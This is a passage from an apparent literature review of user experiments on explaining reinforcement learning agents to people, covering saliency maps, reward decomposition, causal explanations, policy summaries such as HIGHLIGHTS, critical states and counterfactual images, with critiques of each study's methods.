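Ten short days may not be enough for people to work out what is going wrong, but developers can also change the learner. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that algorithms should treat human feedback as a comment on the agent's behaviour. It describes several that already did, but notes that they assumed feedback does not depend on how well the agent currently behaves. Ho and colleagues found that it does, since as the dog improved, their participants gave smaller rewards for the same correct steps.

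### Mistaken beliefs about the world and the learner

Teachers can also be wrong about the environment. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 people helped a cartoon elf plan routes past cliffs to a cookie. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that the ground was firm and the cliff edges safe, and others that the ground was slippery and the edges dangerous. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, or blocking a route with obstacles so that the elf had to plan again.

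People who believed that the ground was slippery favoured routes that kept away from the edges. The researchers estimated that the part of the instructions' effect that passed through people's ratings of the risk of slipping was 0.46 standard deviations on average (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.65), with no significant difference between the kinds of feedback. Some of the effect did not pass through these ratings. Because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the beliefs, the trial is better evidence that the instructions changed the feedback than that they did so by changing beliefs.

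No agent was learning in this trial. The routes came from mathematical models of firm and slippery ground, and the elf never carried them out, so participants could not discover their mistake by watching the elf. The result matters for systems that learn from feedback because inferring a person's wishes from feedback is inverse planning with the roles reversed. If such a system assumes that the person knows the ground is firm, it will take a needless detour as evidence that the person prefers long routes, and asking for a different kind of feedback would not remove this error.

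A teacher who knows the environment may still misunderstand how the robot learns. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure this while people taught a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each lesson, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot followed a fixed rule instead of learning from reward: three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. It never saw the typed text. A language model matched the text to a list of concepts, and a program calculated:

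mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned)

The score was 1 if the robot learned nothing, or if a teacher meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens. The formula ignores concepts that the teacher meant to teach but the robot did not learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey different shapes and different colours, and the robot learns only the colours. The researchers score this as 0.5, but their formula gives 0.

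The study had three groups of 50 people. Those who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught the robot an average of 10.5 of 13 concepts, compared with 9.5 for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 8.9 for those given no feedback. The advantage over the simpler feedback is uncertain because it was barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in a two-sided one. The advantage over no feedback was clearer (p = 0.003).

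The teachers who received mismatch feedback taught better, but they gave the lowest ratings of the three groups when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, averaging 2.06 out of 5. The researchers interpret the better teaching as better understanding. The teachers may have underrated themselves, or the feedback may have helped them correct one lesson after another without working out the rule. Asking them what the robot would learn from three new tokens could have shown which explanation was right.

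### Checking people's words against the agent

Open answers show which concepts people use, at least when the questions don't supply them. They can't show whether those concepts are correct, and *Can you see how I learn?* did not assess correctness when coding the answers. It recorded a statement that the robot "split the room into four quadrants" in the same way as a statement that the robot decided "to repeat movements that have been successful".

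The cleaning robot was simple enough that both statements can be checked. Nothing in its table of Q-values stood for a quarter of the room, so the first statement is wrong about how it learned, even if its path seemed to fit that description. The second is a fair summary of Q-learning in everyday language. Only eight answers mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, but counting technical terms would have missed people who understood the process without using them.

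In one of their experiments, Ho and colleagues could check people's judgements against a known answer, because the dog that 37 people taught was programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. People's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its programmed ability. On the last day, the dog walked the six-step loop through the garden, and people's feedback added up to +0.67 on average. Because that total was positive, the feedback would have taught a reward-maximising learner to keep repeating the loop, even though people could tell how well the dog was doing.

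## Experiments on explaining single decisions

People who only watch an agent have to guess the reasons for its moves. Researchers have tried to supply those reasons by explaining each decision, and have then tested whether people understand the agent better. Some asked people to describe how the agent decides. Others asked them to predict its next action or find the cause of a failure.

### How saliency maps and reward bars work

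A *saliency map* is a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. One way to make one is to change, or *perturb*, part of the input and measure how much the agent's output changes. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the strategy game described in the first section. The agent controls a tank and chooses among four targets, which may include enemy forts and friendly cities. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when friends do.

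The program that makes the maps takes one object at a time and alters one property. It turns a friend into an enemy, for example, or a large fort into a small one. It also raises and lowers the object's health by 30 per cent and keeps the larger of the two effects. After each change, it runs the agent's neural network again and calculates:

saliency = |Q-value after the change − Q-value before the change|

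Suppose attacking an enemy fort is worth 60 points. If that value falls to 45 when the fort has less health and rises to 72 when it has more, the saliency of the fort's health is 15. If the value falls to −40 when the fort becomes friendly, the saliency of its allegiance is 100. The program then colours each object on a scale from black (no effect) to white (the largest effect).

The formula discards the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show whether more health would make the fort a better or worse target. Each map also covers the value of only one action. If a change in the tank's own health lowered the value of all four attacks equally, the maps would highlight the tank, but the agent's choice would stay the same.

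*Reward decomposition* splits a Q-value into the kinds of reward that make it up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c is a kind of reward, and Q_c(s, a) is the discounted total of that reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Anderson and colleagues used six kinds: damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and the destruction of each. They showed people each Q_c value as a bar. The numbers below are invented and leave out two kinds of reward that are zero for both actions.

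| Kind of reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 60 | 35 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 90 | 100 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −20 | −15 |
| Town or city destroyed | −40 | −45 |
| **Total (Q-value)** | **90** | **75** |

The totals show that the agent prefers the large fort, but only the parts show why. The agent expects 10 fewer points from destroying enemy forts but 25 more from damaging them, and the other two differences cancel out.

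The agent learned each part with a separate neural network. After every move in training, it updated each part by this rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of kind c from that move, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. This is a version of the SARSA algorithm. Q-learning instead uses the highest-valued next action, even if the agent takes a different one. All the parts use the same next action. If each used the best action for its own kind of reward, the parts would be based on different future actions, and their sum would not be the value of any one way of playing.

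The agent adds up the parts and takes the action with the highest total, so the bars show numbers that determine its choice rather than a guess made afterwards about its reasons.

### The strategy game experiment

Anderson and colleagues recruited participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most had experience with strategy games. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants looked at the game and clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack. They saw the agent's action and any explanation only after clicking, so an explanation could help them predict later actions but not the current one.

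At the end, people described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and deducted a little for mistakes.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, gave better descriptions than people who had not (p = 0.012). The corresponding advantage for saliency maps was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

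Some of the benefit of the reward bars may have come from how the researchers introduced them. The tutorial described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", and writing that the agent tried to maximise its score earned a quarter of the marks. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars.

Predictions did not improve in the same way. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group became more accurate during the session, though the decision points varied so much in difficulty that a small improvement would have been hard to detect. But at three of them, as the first section described, the control group was the most accurate and the group with the most information was the least.

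The reasons people gave at one of these points suggest how this happened. A participant in the control group correctly expected the agent to attack a certain enemy because it had the least health. One who had seen both explanations chose the wrong target, thinking that the agent favoured enemies with more health. Participants' descriptions of the agent earned marks for including that preference. A rule that is right in general can improve someone's description of the agent and still mislead them about a particular decision.

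Too much information was probably also a problem. People who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. They had up to four rows of saliency maps to study, while the group with only saliency maps had one. Their difficulties may therefore have come from the number of maps as much as from combining two kinds of explanation.

The reward bars did seem to help people predict one of the agent's odd habits. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, and at one decision point 77 per cent of people failed to predict this. Many expected the agent to defend a friendly city from the tank. At all three decision points with enemy tanks, the two groups that saw reward bars made the most accurate predictions. People could see from the bars that none of the six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank. However, the researchers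 noticed this pattern after looking at the results, so it needs another test.

The bars also changed how people made their predictions. Many who had seen them tried to imagine the bars for each action and picked the action with the tallest one. An explanation can also draw attention away from the situation it is meant to explain. People who saw only the bars referred to the game's current state significantly less often than the other groups did. At one decision point they all predicted the wrong action, and the researchers suspect they had overlooked the tank's own health.

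### A fault that people could see only in the bars

The trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option. Yet the bars often showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and attribute it to the SARSA learning algorithm.

During training, the agent sometimes explored by choosing a target at random, and some of those targets were friends. SARSA learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves, so every Q-value included the expected loss from hitting friends later. Suppose half the objects are friendly and the agent loses 100 points for hitting one. If it picks a target at random on 10 per cent of its moves, it hits a friend on 5 per cent of all moves and loses an average of 5 points a move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected future loss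 is as much as 45 points in a long game. The exploration stopped when training ended, but the Q-values still included these losses. Q-learning largely avoids this effect because its update rule uses the best next action instead of one that may be random.

Only eight of the 124 participants showed they had noticed the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. The participant with the highest-scoring description wrote that the agent even came to place a positive value on its own destruction, since a longer life might force it to attack its allies. People who saw only the agent's behaviour had little chance of discovering the paranoia, but about half of all participants saw the bars, and most of them missed it too.

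The same bars can therefore help developers find a fault in training but be too much for ordinary users. People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The screen showed 24 bars even though the game had only four possible actions.

### What a saliency map can establish

Saliency maps are easier to take in than reward bars, but people can read too much into them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used the maps with reinforcement learning agents. They found that the researchers' explanations could be highly subjective and were "often unfalsifiable", meaning no observation could prove them wrong. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis about what would happen if something in the game were different, and evaluated three types of map this way on Atari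 games. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin shows why the distinction matters. If a saliency map from one of its training levels had highlighted the coin, a viewer might have concluded that the coin was the agent's goal. But the map would look much the same if the agent used the coin as a sign that the end of the level was near, and the viewer would have to move the coin to find out which explanation was right.

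Defenders of saliency maps can answer that a perturbation is already a small experiment. If changing an object changes the Q-value, the value depends on that object in that situation. This is enough for some purposes. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers added "hint" pixels to the screens of Atari games, and some agents learned to rely on them. Saliency maps helped people without AI expertise spot these agents, because the maps highlighted something irrelevant to the game.

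The kind of perturbation also matters. A blurred patch of screen may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its reaction may reveal little about normal play. Anderson and colleagues changed whole objects instead. Replacing a large fort with a small one, for example, produces a scene that is normal in their game. But their program measured only the change in the Q-value and didn't let the agent play on from the altered position, which is necessary to support claims about its strategy.

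Atrey and colleagues' main point still holds despite this defence, because a saliency map shows what the agent responds to but not why. The experiment with the strategy game gives only weak evidence that the maps help people work out why. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent played differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. Half of all participants saw the maps, so chance alone would give about seven or eight.

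### Answers to "why?" and "why not?"

Saliency maps and reward bars leave people to work out for themselves why an agent acted as it did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tried to state the reasons in words. They used A2C, a reinforcement learning method, to train an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions.

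The researchers drew by hand a diagram of causes and effects in the game. In it, building a supply depot leads to more depots, more depots lead to a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. As the agent trained, a program used the agent's experience to estimate the strength of each link.

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the chain from the action to the reward and reports its beginning and end. To answer "why not", it compares the chains for the agent's action and the action the person asked about. If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the program finds that the agent has one depot but would need three before a barracks became the better choice. It answers that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

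The experiment had 120 online participants in four equal groups. They watched five short clips and, except in the control group, asked questions about the agent's actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer scored 2, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Difference from no explanation |
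|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | p = 0.006 |
| Causal, with actions in more detail | 10.20 | p = 0.097 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 | p = 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned little from the clips. When only correct answers counted, people with causal explanations averaged about 5.5 out of 8, compared with 4.2 for people with none. The benefit was clear but moderate, and the extra detail did not increase it.

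The groups showed no significant differences in trust, measured by how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not have been a trustworthy player. If it played badly, people who understood it better would have had no reason to trust it more. Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but they did not report significantly better understanding.

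Several differences could explain why predictions improved here but not in Anderson and colleagues' game. The StarCraft participants saw all the explanations before the test, and half of the test questions involved causal chains they had already seen. They did slightly worse on the other half. They also chose from a few descriptions of possible actions, whereas Anderson and colleagues' participants had to weigh four objects in a new arrangement each time. Since the games, explanations and tests all differed, the comparison can't show that causal explanations are better than reward bars.

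Unlike reward bars, causal explanations come from a separate model of how actions change the game, so they may give reasons that played no part in the agent's choice. Madumal and colleagues checked the model by using it to predict the agent's actions. It was right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft but only about 57 per cent for a simulated walking robot, so explanations of the robot's actions would often have been misleading.

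### When a comparison helps

A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not?" by comparing what the agent did with something else it might have done. People often explain things to one another this way, and such explanations can be shorter because they leave out what the listener already knows.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this advantage using whole policies for moving through a maze. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other. They then predicted another player's moves using decision trees, in which a reader answers yes-or-no questions and follows the branches to an answer. Every branch of a complete tree ended in an action, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice".

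The main measure was response time, because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and expected most answers to be right. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 92 per cent, with no significant differences. Contrastive trees were never significantly better than complete ones. People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large (p < 0.001) and when the complete tree was small and the contrastive one large (p = 0.004). When the contrastive tree was smaller, they took about as long with either.

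The players followed randomly generated rules instead of trained policies, so the experiment studied how people read explanations, not learned behaviour. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the rest were probably better than average at reading decision trees.

The result is weak evidence against answering "why not?" questions. Narayanan and colleagues made people memorise Alice's policy and recall it during the task, which may have taken up the time that a shorter tree saved. But someone who asks why an agent didn't build a barracks already has the alternative in mind.

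### Showing what the agent expected to see

When a robot fails, its user may care less about why it acted as it did than about what to change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents an explanation for this purpose, which shows how the surroundings would have had to differ for the agent to do what the person wanted.

Researchers used DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will see after taking a given action. They added a model that works backwards, from an action and its result to the situation that came before. Suppose a person wanted the robot to pick up a cup, but it walked past. The world model predicts the scene after the robot picks up the cup, and the reverse model generates a picture of the scene in which the robot would have done so. If the picture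 shows the cup in a different place, the person can see what went wrong.

The experiment used a simple game in which simulated robots made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. In four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and the robot failed or worked inefficiently. The 70 participants watched a video and looked at four snapshots from each scenario. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the robot had expected to see. All participants then tried to identify the problem by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so the chance of guessing correctly was 1 in 16.

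| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

These are large differences, and people with the extra pictures took no longer to answer. They also reported less mental effort, unlike the people who saw reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' experiment. A picture of an expected kitchen is easy to compare with the real one, whereas reward bars require people to weigh many numbers.

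The researchers made the task easier than it would be with most robots. They trained each agent in one unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The picture of what the agent expected was therefore probably close to the original layout, and people could find the fault by spotting what had changed. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single layout to expect. An ordinary picture of the room before the change might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

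People who saw the expected scenes also gave significantly higher ratings of trust (p = 0.034). They had watched the agent struggle in all four scenarios, so the higher ratings are not evidence of calibrated trust. One survey item was about wariness of "the tool", so some people may have been rating the explanations and not the robot. Singh and colleagues hope that people will use such pictures to change a robot's surroundings and correct its behaviour, but they did not test this.

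### Policies that people can read

A readable policy needs no separate explanation, but people have to be able to use the format. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of presenting the policy of a simulated car on a motorway: a decision tree, a plain text description, a simplified and indented text, and a program of if-else statements.

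The 231 online participants watched a video of the car, then predicted its next actions in four short clips. They then repeated the task with the help of one of the four formats. People with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four answers right than people with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and 1.1 more than people with the plain text. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The format had no significant effect on their trust in the car.

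People with little experience of computer science had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, after the researchers adjusted for their scores before seeing the explanation. One participant called the program "functionally useless". *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), a fuller report of the same experiment, reports that only 46 participants had any computer science experience. The overall advantage of the tree may therefore not apply to most people.

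The preference for text may not be general either. *Why?* (2021) tested a visual system called PolicyExplainer, and all ten participants preferred its pictures to text explanations. Several complained that the text was long and hard to follow. Such preferences may depend on how well the researchers wrote the text and drew the pictures.

The car may not have been a learned agent. Tambwekar and colleagues developed a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy written by a person, but they took the tree for this experiment from a collection that online workers had written. The experiment therefore shows how well people use different formats, but not whether they would find a learned policy as easy to follow. Training can produce trees that are much larger or depend on things nobody would think of.

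*ReShap* shows that a learned policy can be put in a readable form and still be hard to understand. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, let each trained agent play 1,000 games, and recorded its action in every situation. They then trained a decision tree, a simpler model, to choose the same actions. In Ms. Pacman, the trees copied from two of the three agents earned almost exactly the same scores as the originals. The third agent always took the same action, so copying it did not test the method.

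The Ms. Pacman trees, however, use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, instead of referring to ghosts or dots. In one example, the tree selects action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These conditions are easy to check, but nobody knows what the features mean. A tree for a game about landing a spacecraft is much clearer because its features are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One branch fires the main engine when the craft is falling too fast.

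Good play doesn't prove that a copy is accurate either. For one of the spacecraft agents, a decision tree chose the same action in 78 per cent of situations but earned less than half the agent's score. Another simple model, a logistic regression, agreed in only 73 per cent but earned almost twice the agent's score. Qian and colleagues treat the score as the more important measure. That makes sense for someone who plans to replace the agent with the copy, but a copy that scores almost twice as high is a poor explanation of how the agent plays.

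In another test, 50 people used a Ms. Pacman tree to work out an action in each of four situations. The correct answer was the tree's action, even if the original agent would have acted differently, so the test measured how well people could follow the tree. Someone who followed the spacecraft tree correctly would still be wrong about the original agent in more than one in five situations.

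## Experiments on conveying a whole strategy or goal

A person can understand several of an agent's decisions and still not know how it plays in general. Researchers have therefore tried to explain whole policies, mostly by showing people selected clips of the agent and letting them draw their own conclusions. They then ask people what the agent is trying to do, or which of two agents they would rather rely on.

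### Choosing which moments to show

An agent passes through thousands of states, and most of them are uneventful. A *policy summary* is a short selection of situations that shows how the agent behaves in general. A widely used way to make one is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018. It scores each state by how much a wrong move there could cost:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

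Suppose the agent has three actions. In one state their Q-values are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, so the state's importance is 0.2 and the choice hardly matters. In another they are 5, 1 and −20, so the importance is 25. The best action has the same value in both states, but the program will choose the second state over the first for its summary because a mistake there would reduce the agent's expected reward much more.

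The program runs the agent through many games and keeps the highest-scoring states, along with the moments just before and after them. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original experiments used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. All five clips could easily show the same kind of narrow escape, so Amir and Amir also made a version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

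Amir and Amir tested both versions of HIGHLIGHTS with three Ms. Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time. In two experiments, with 40 and 48 participants, people watched summaries of two agents and picked the better player. They were right significantly more often with either version than with clips sampled at random from the agents' play. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the two agents that were closest in ability.

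Huber and colleagues had to change the formula when they applied it to a version of the game with nine actions. Some of these actions, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect, and two of the three agents clearly neglected certain actions. An agent learns little about actions it never tries, so their Q-values may be far too low and make a harmless state look dangerous. The researchers instead used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. This gives 0.1 and 4 for the two states above, so their order stays the same. But a state with Q-values of 5, 4.9 and −20 scores 25 under the original formula and only 0.1 under the new one. The new formula gives high scores to states where only one action will do, whereas under the original a state scores highly if some mistake would be disastrous.

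Either way, the selection depends on the agent's estimates. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values near a ghost will be almost equal, and the program will tend to leave those states out. The clips also come from recorded play, so a summary of the CoinRun agent on its training levels would never have shown it running past the coin, because the coin was always at the end.

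Unusual moments can also mislead viewers about an agent's ability. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested summaries with one clip for each of several kinds of noteworthy situation. Half of the clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was uncertain, and viewers underestimated how well the agents performed. The paper suggests adding figures for overall performance. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that summaries work for visual tasks but not for agents such as personal assistants, whose behaviour people cannot simply watch.

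### Critical states and the decision to step in

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea to help people decide when to rely on a robot. They called a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The threshold t sets how large the difference must be. In the earlier example, the left-hand side is 0.1 for the first state and about 9.7 for the second. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people could spot a badly trained policy from its critical states. For example, a self-driving car has been badly trained if it treats stopping at an empty crossing as critical, or does not treat stopping at a red light as critical.

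In a first experiment, 72 people judged policies for the game Pong. The researchers built each set of critical states to contain at most one kind of error. When a state showed the policy taking the wrong action, people trusted the policy much less and were less willing to deploy it (p < 0.0001). When a critical state was missing, their ratings did not fall significantly. People may find it hard to notice what a summary leaves out, yet a missing state could be the only sign that a policy has overlooked a danger.

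For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to drive on a simulated motorway. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards the agent for acting randomly, so it learns to act deliberately only where its choice matters. The better policy trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once every 640 steps and failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people judged both policies. Some saw ten critical states from each, some saw randomly selected states and some watched one minute of driving.

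The researchers hoped that seeing critical states would lead people to reject a bad policy, but the experiment did not show this. Participants rated how much they trusted each policy and whether they would deploy it, but they did not have to accept or reject either. The ratings of people who had seen critical states leaned towards the better policy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

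The groups differed more clearly when the researchers showed people particular traffic scenes and asked how likely they would be to take control. People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no such distinction.

This is some evidence of calibrated trust, but nobody took control of a car. The analysis also combined answers about seven scenes, so it shows that people were warier of the worse policy in general, but not that they would have stepped in where it fails. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either policy. The two policies crashed at such similar rates that it is hard to tell whether the extra reliance was justified.

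### Adding saliency maps or reward bars

A summary shows what an agent does but leaves the viewer to work out why. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to the clips to try to supply some of the reasons. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. The first agent earned the game's normal score, the second earned points only for energy pills, and the third earned the normal score but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

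The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent. Half of them saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half saw randomly sampled clips. About half of each group saw saliency maps laid over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects they thought were most important to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better player. The researchers hid the score so that participants could not use it to choose.

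Huber and colleagues found that the choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips identified the important objects significantly better and were more satisfied. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also chose the better player significantly more often. The maps made no significant difference, although people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips tended to write better descriptions of the agents. Anderson and colleagues had found a similarly weak benefit for descriptions in their strategy game.

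Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. The highlighting was hard to follow because it changed as the video played, and people did not always know what to conclude from it. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. The maps may also have contained less information than they appeared to. The researchers made them by tracing the Q-value back through the neural network, and checked the method by scrambling the network layer by layer. The maps did not depend enough on the final layers to properly distinguish the reasons for one action from the reasons for another.

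The effect of the clips also matters for experiments on single decisions, because researchers must choose which decisions to explain. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice may itself substantially affect how well people understand the agent.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which show how much each kind of reward contributes to a Q-value. They used a version of DQN to train four drivers on a simulated motorway and three Ms. Pacman agents. The drivers earned different rewards:

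| Driver | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Keeping to the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pacman study had 159. Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time and said which one mattered more to the agent, or whether it had no preference.

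Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS summaries improved them only in the Ms. Pacman study, and only among people who saw no bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues argue that the combination did help when an agent's preferences were close. For the agent Fast and Furious, people who saw both were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw bars for randomly sampled states. But the confidence intervals overlap widely (41 to 69 per cent and 34 to 54 per cent), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

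The test also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. It asked which reward mattered more, and the bars show the size of each one. The connection was even closer in Ms. Pacman. The agent that weighted all rewards normally still concentrated on dots, the least valuable items, because the maze contains so many. The researchers therefore couldn't take the correct answers from the reward function and instead worked them out from each agent's Q-values and actions. The bars showed participants the components of those same Q-values, so someone could do well by reading the chart and still be unable to predict how the agent would play.

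### Pictures of a changed game

Another way to explain an agent's strategy is with a *counterfactual explanation*, which shows a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pacman agent that does not take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost or may have failed to find the route. If it would take that route with the ghost removed from the picture, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

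To make such pictures, the researchers recorded many screens and grouped them by the action the agent chose. They then trained a neural network to turn a screen from one group into one that would belong to another. The training penalised pictures that looked unrealistic or did not seem to belong to the new group. It also penalised pictures that the network could not turn back into the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

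The researchers checked the new pictures by feeding them back to the agents. For three Ms. Pacman agents, the new pictures produced the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for an older method. About half of the new pictures were not true counterfactuals, because the agent would not have acted as the caption stated.

The new pictures still helped people identify agents' strategies. In an experiment, 81 participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV situations for each of three agents and tried to pick the object at the centre of its strategy. Two agents had learned with DQN, one from the normal score and one from energy pills alone. The third had learned to stay alive with ACER, another reinforcement learning method. People with the new pictures identified an average of 1.65 strategies out of three, compared with 1.18 for people with the older kind of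 picture (p = 0.038) and 0.80 for people with none (p = 0.001). Both differences were significant.

Excluding participants may have exaggerated this benefit. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the group with the new pictures and nobody from the group without pictures. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the pictures, which could not apply to people who had none. The people left in the first group may therefore have been more attentive than those in the second.

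Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose an agent for a particular job. The researchers asked which agent would score more points and which would survive longer, and found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest that people often expect the agent that lives longest to score the most. Someone with that expectation could understand the survival agent's goal and still wrongly choose it as the higher scorer. The survival agent lasted 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the others, but scored only 944 points. The agent trained on the normal score earned 2,036, because eating ghosts earns so many points.

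*GANterfactual-RL* also compares its results with those of the two combined-explanation studies. It reports that participants scored 37 per cent of the maximum with saliency maps, about half with the new counterfactual pictures and 60 per cent with reward bars. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and scoring differed and only the task with reward bars let people read the answer from the explanation.

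### Comparing two agents and asking for clips

Separate summaries are not always a good way to compare two agents, because both summaries may show dramatic moments in which the agents do the same thing. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *"I Don't Think So"*, instead summarise the situations in which two agents disagree about what to do. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that earlier summary methods, including those for comparing agents, require a fixed set of distinct actions. It proposes choosing clips by how far the two policies diverge.

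A summary of where two agents disagree would suit a choice between agents like Huang and colleagues' two drivers, which performed about equally well overall but differed in a few situations. It cannot show whether either driver is good enough to use, because it leaves out any mistake that both would make.

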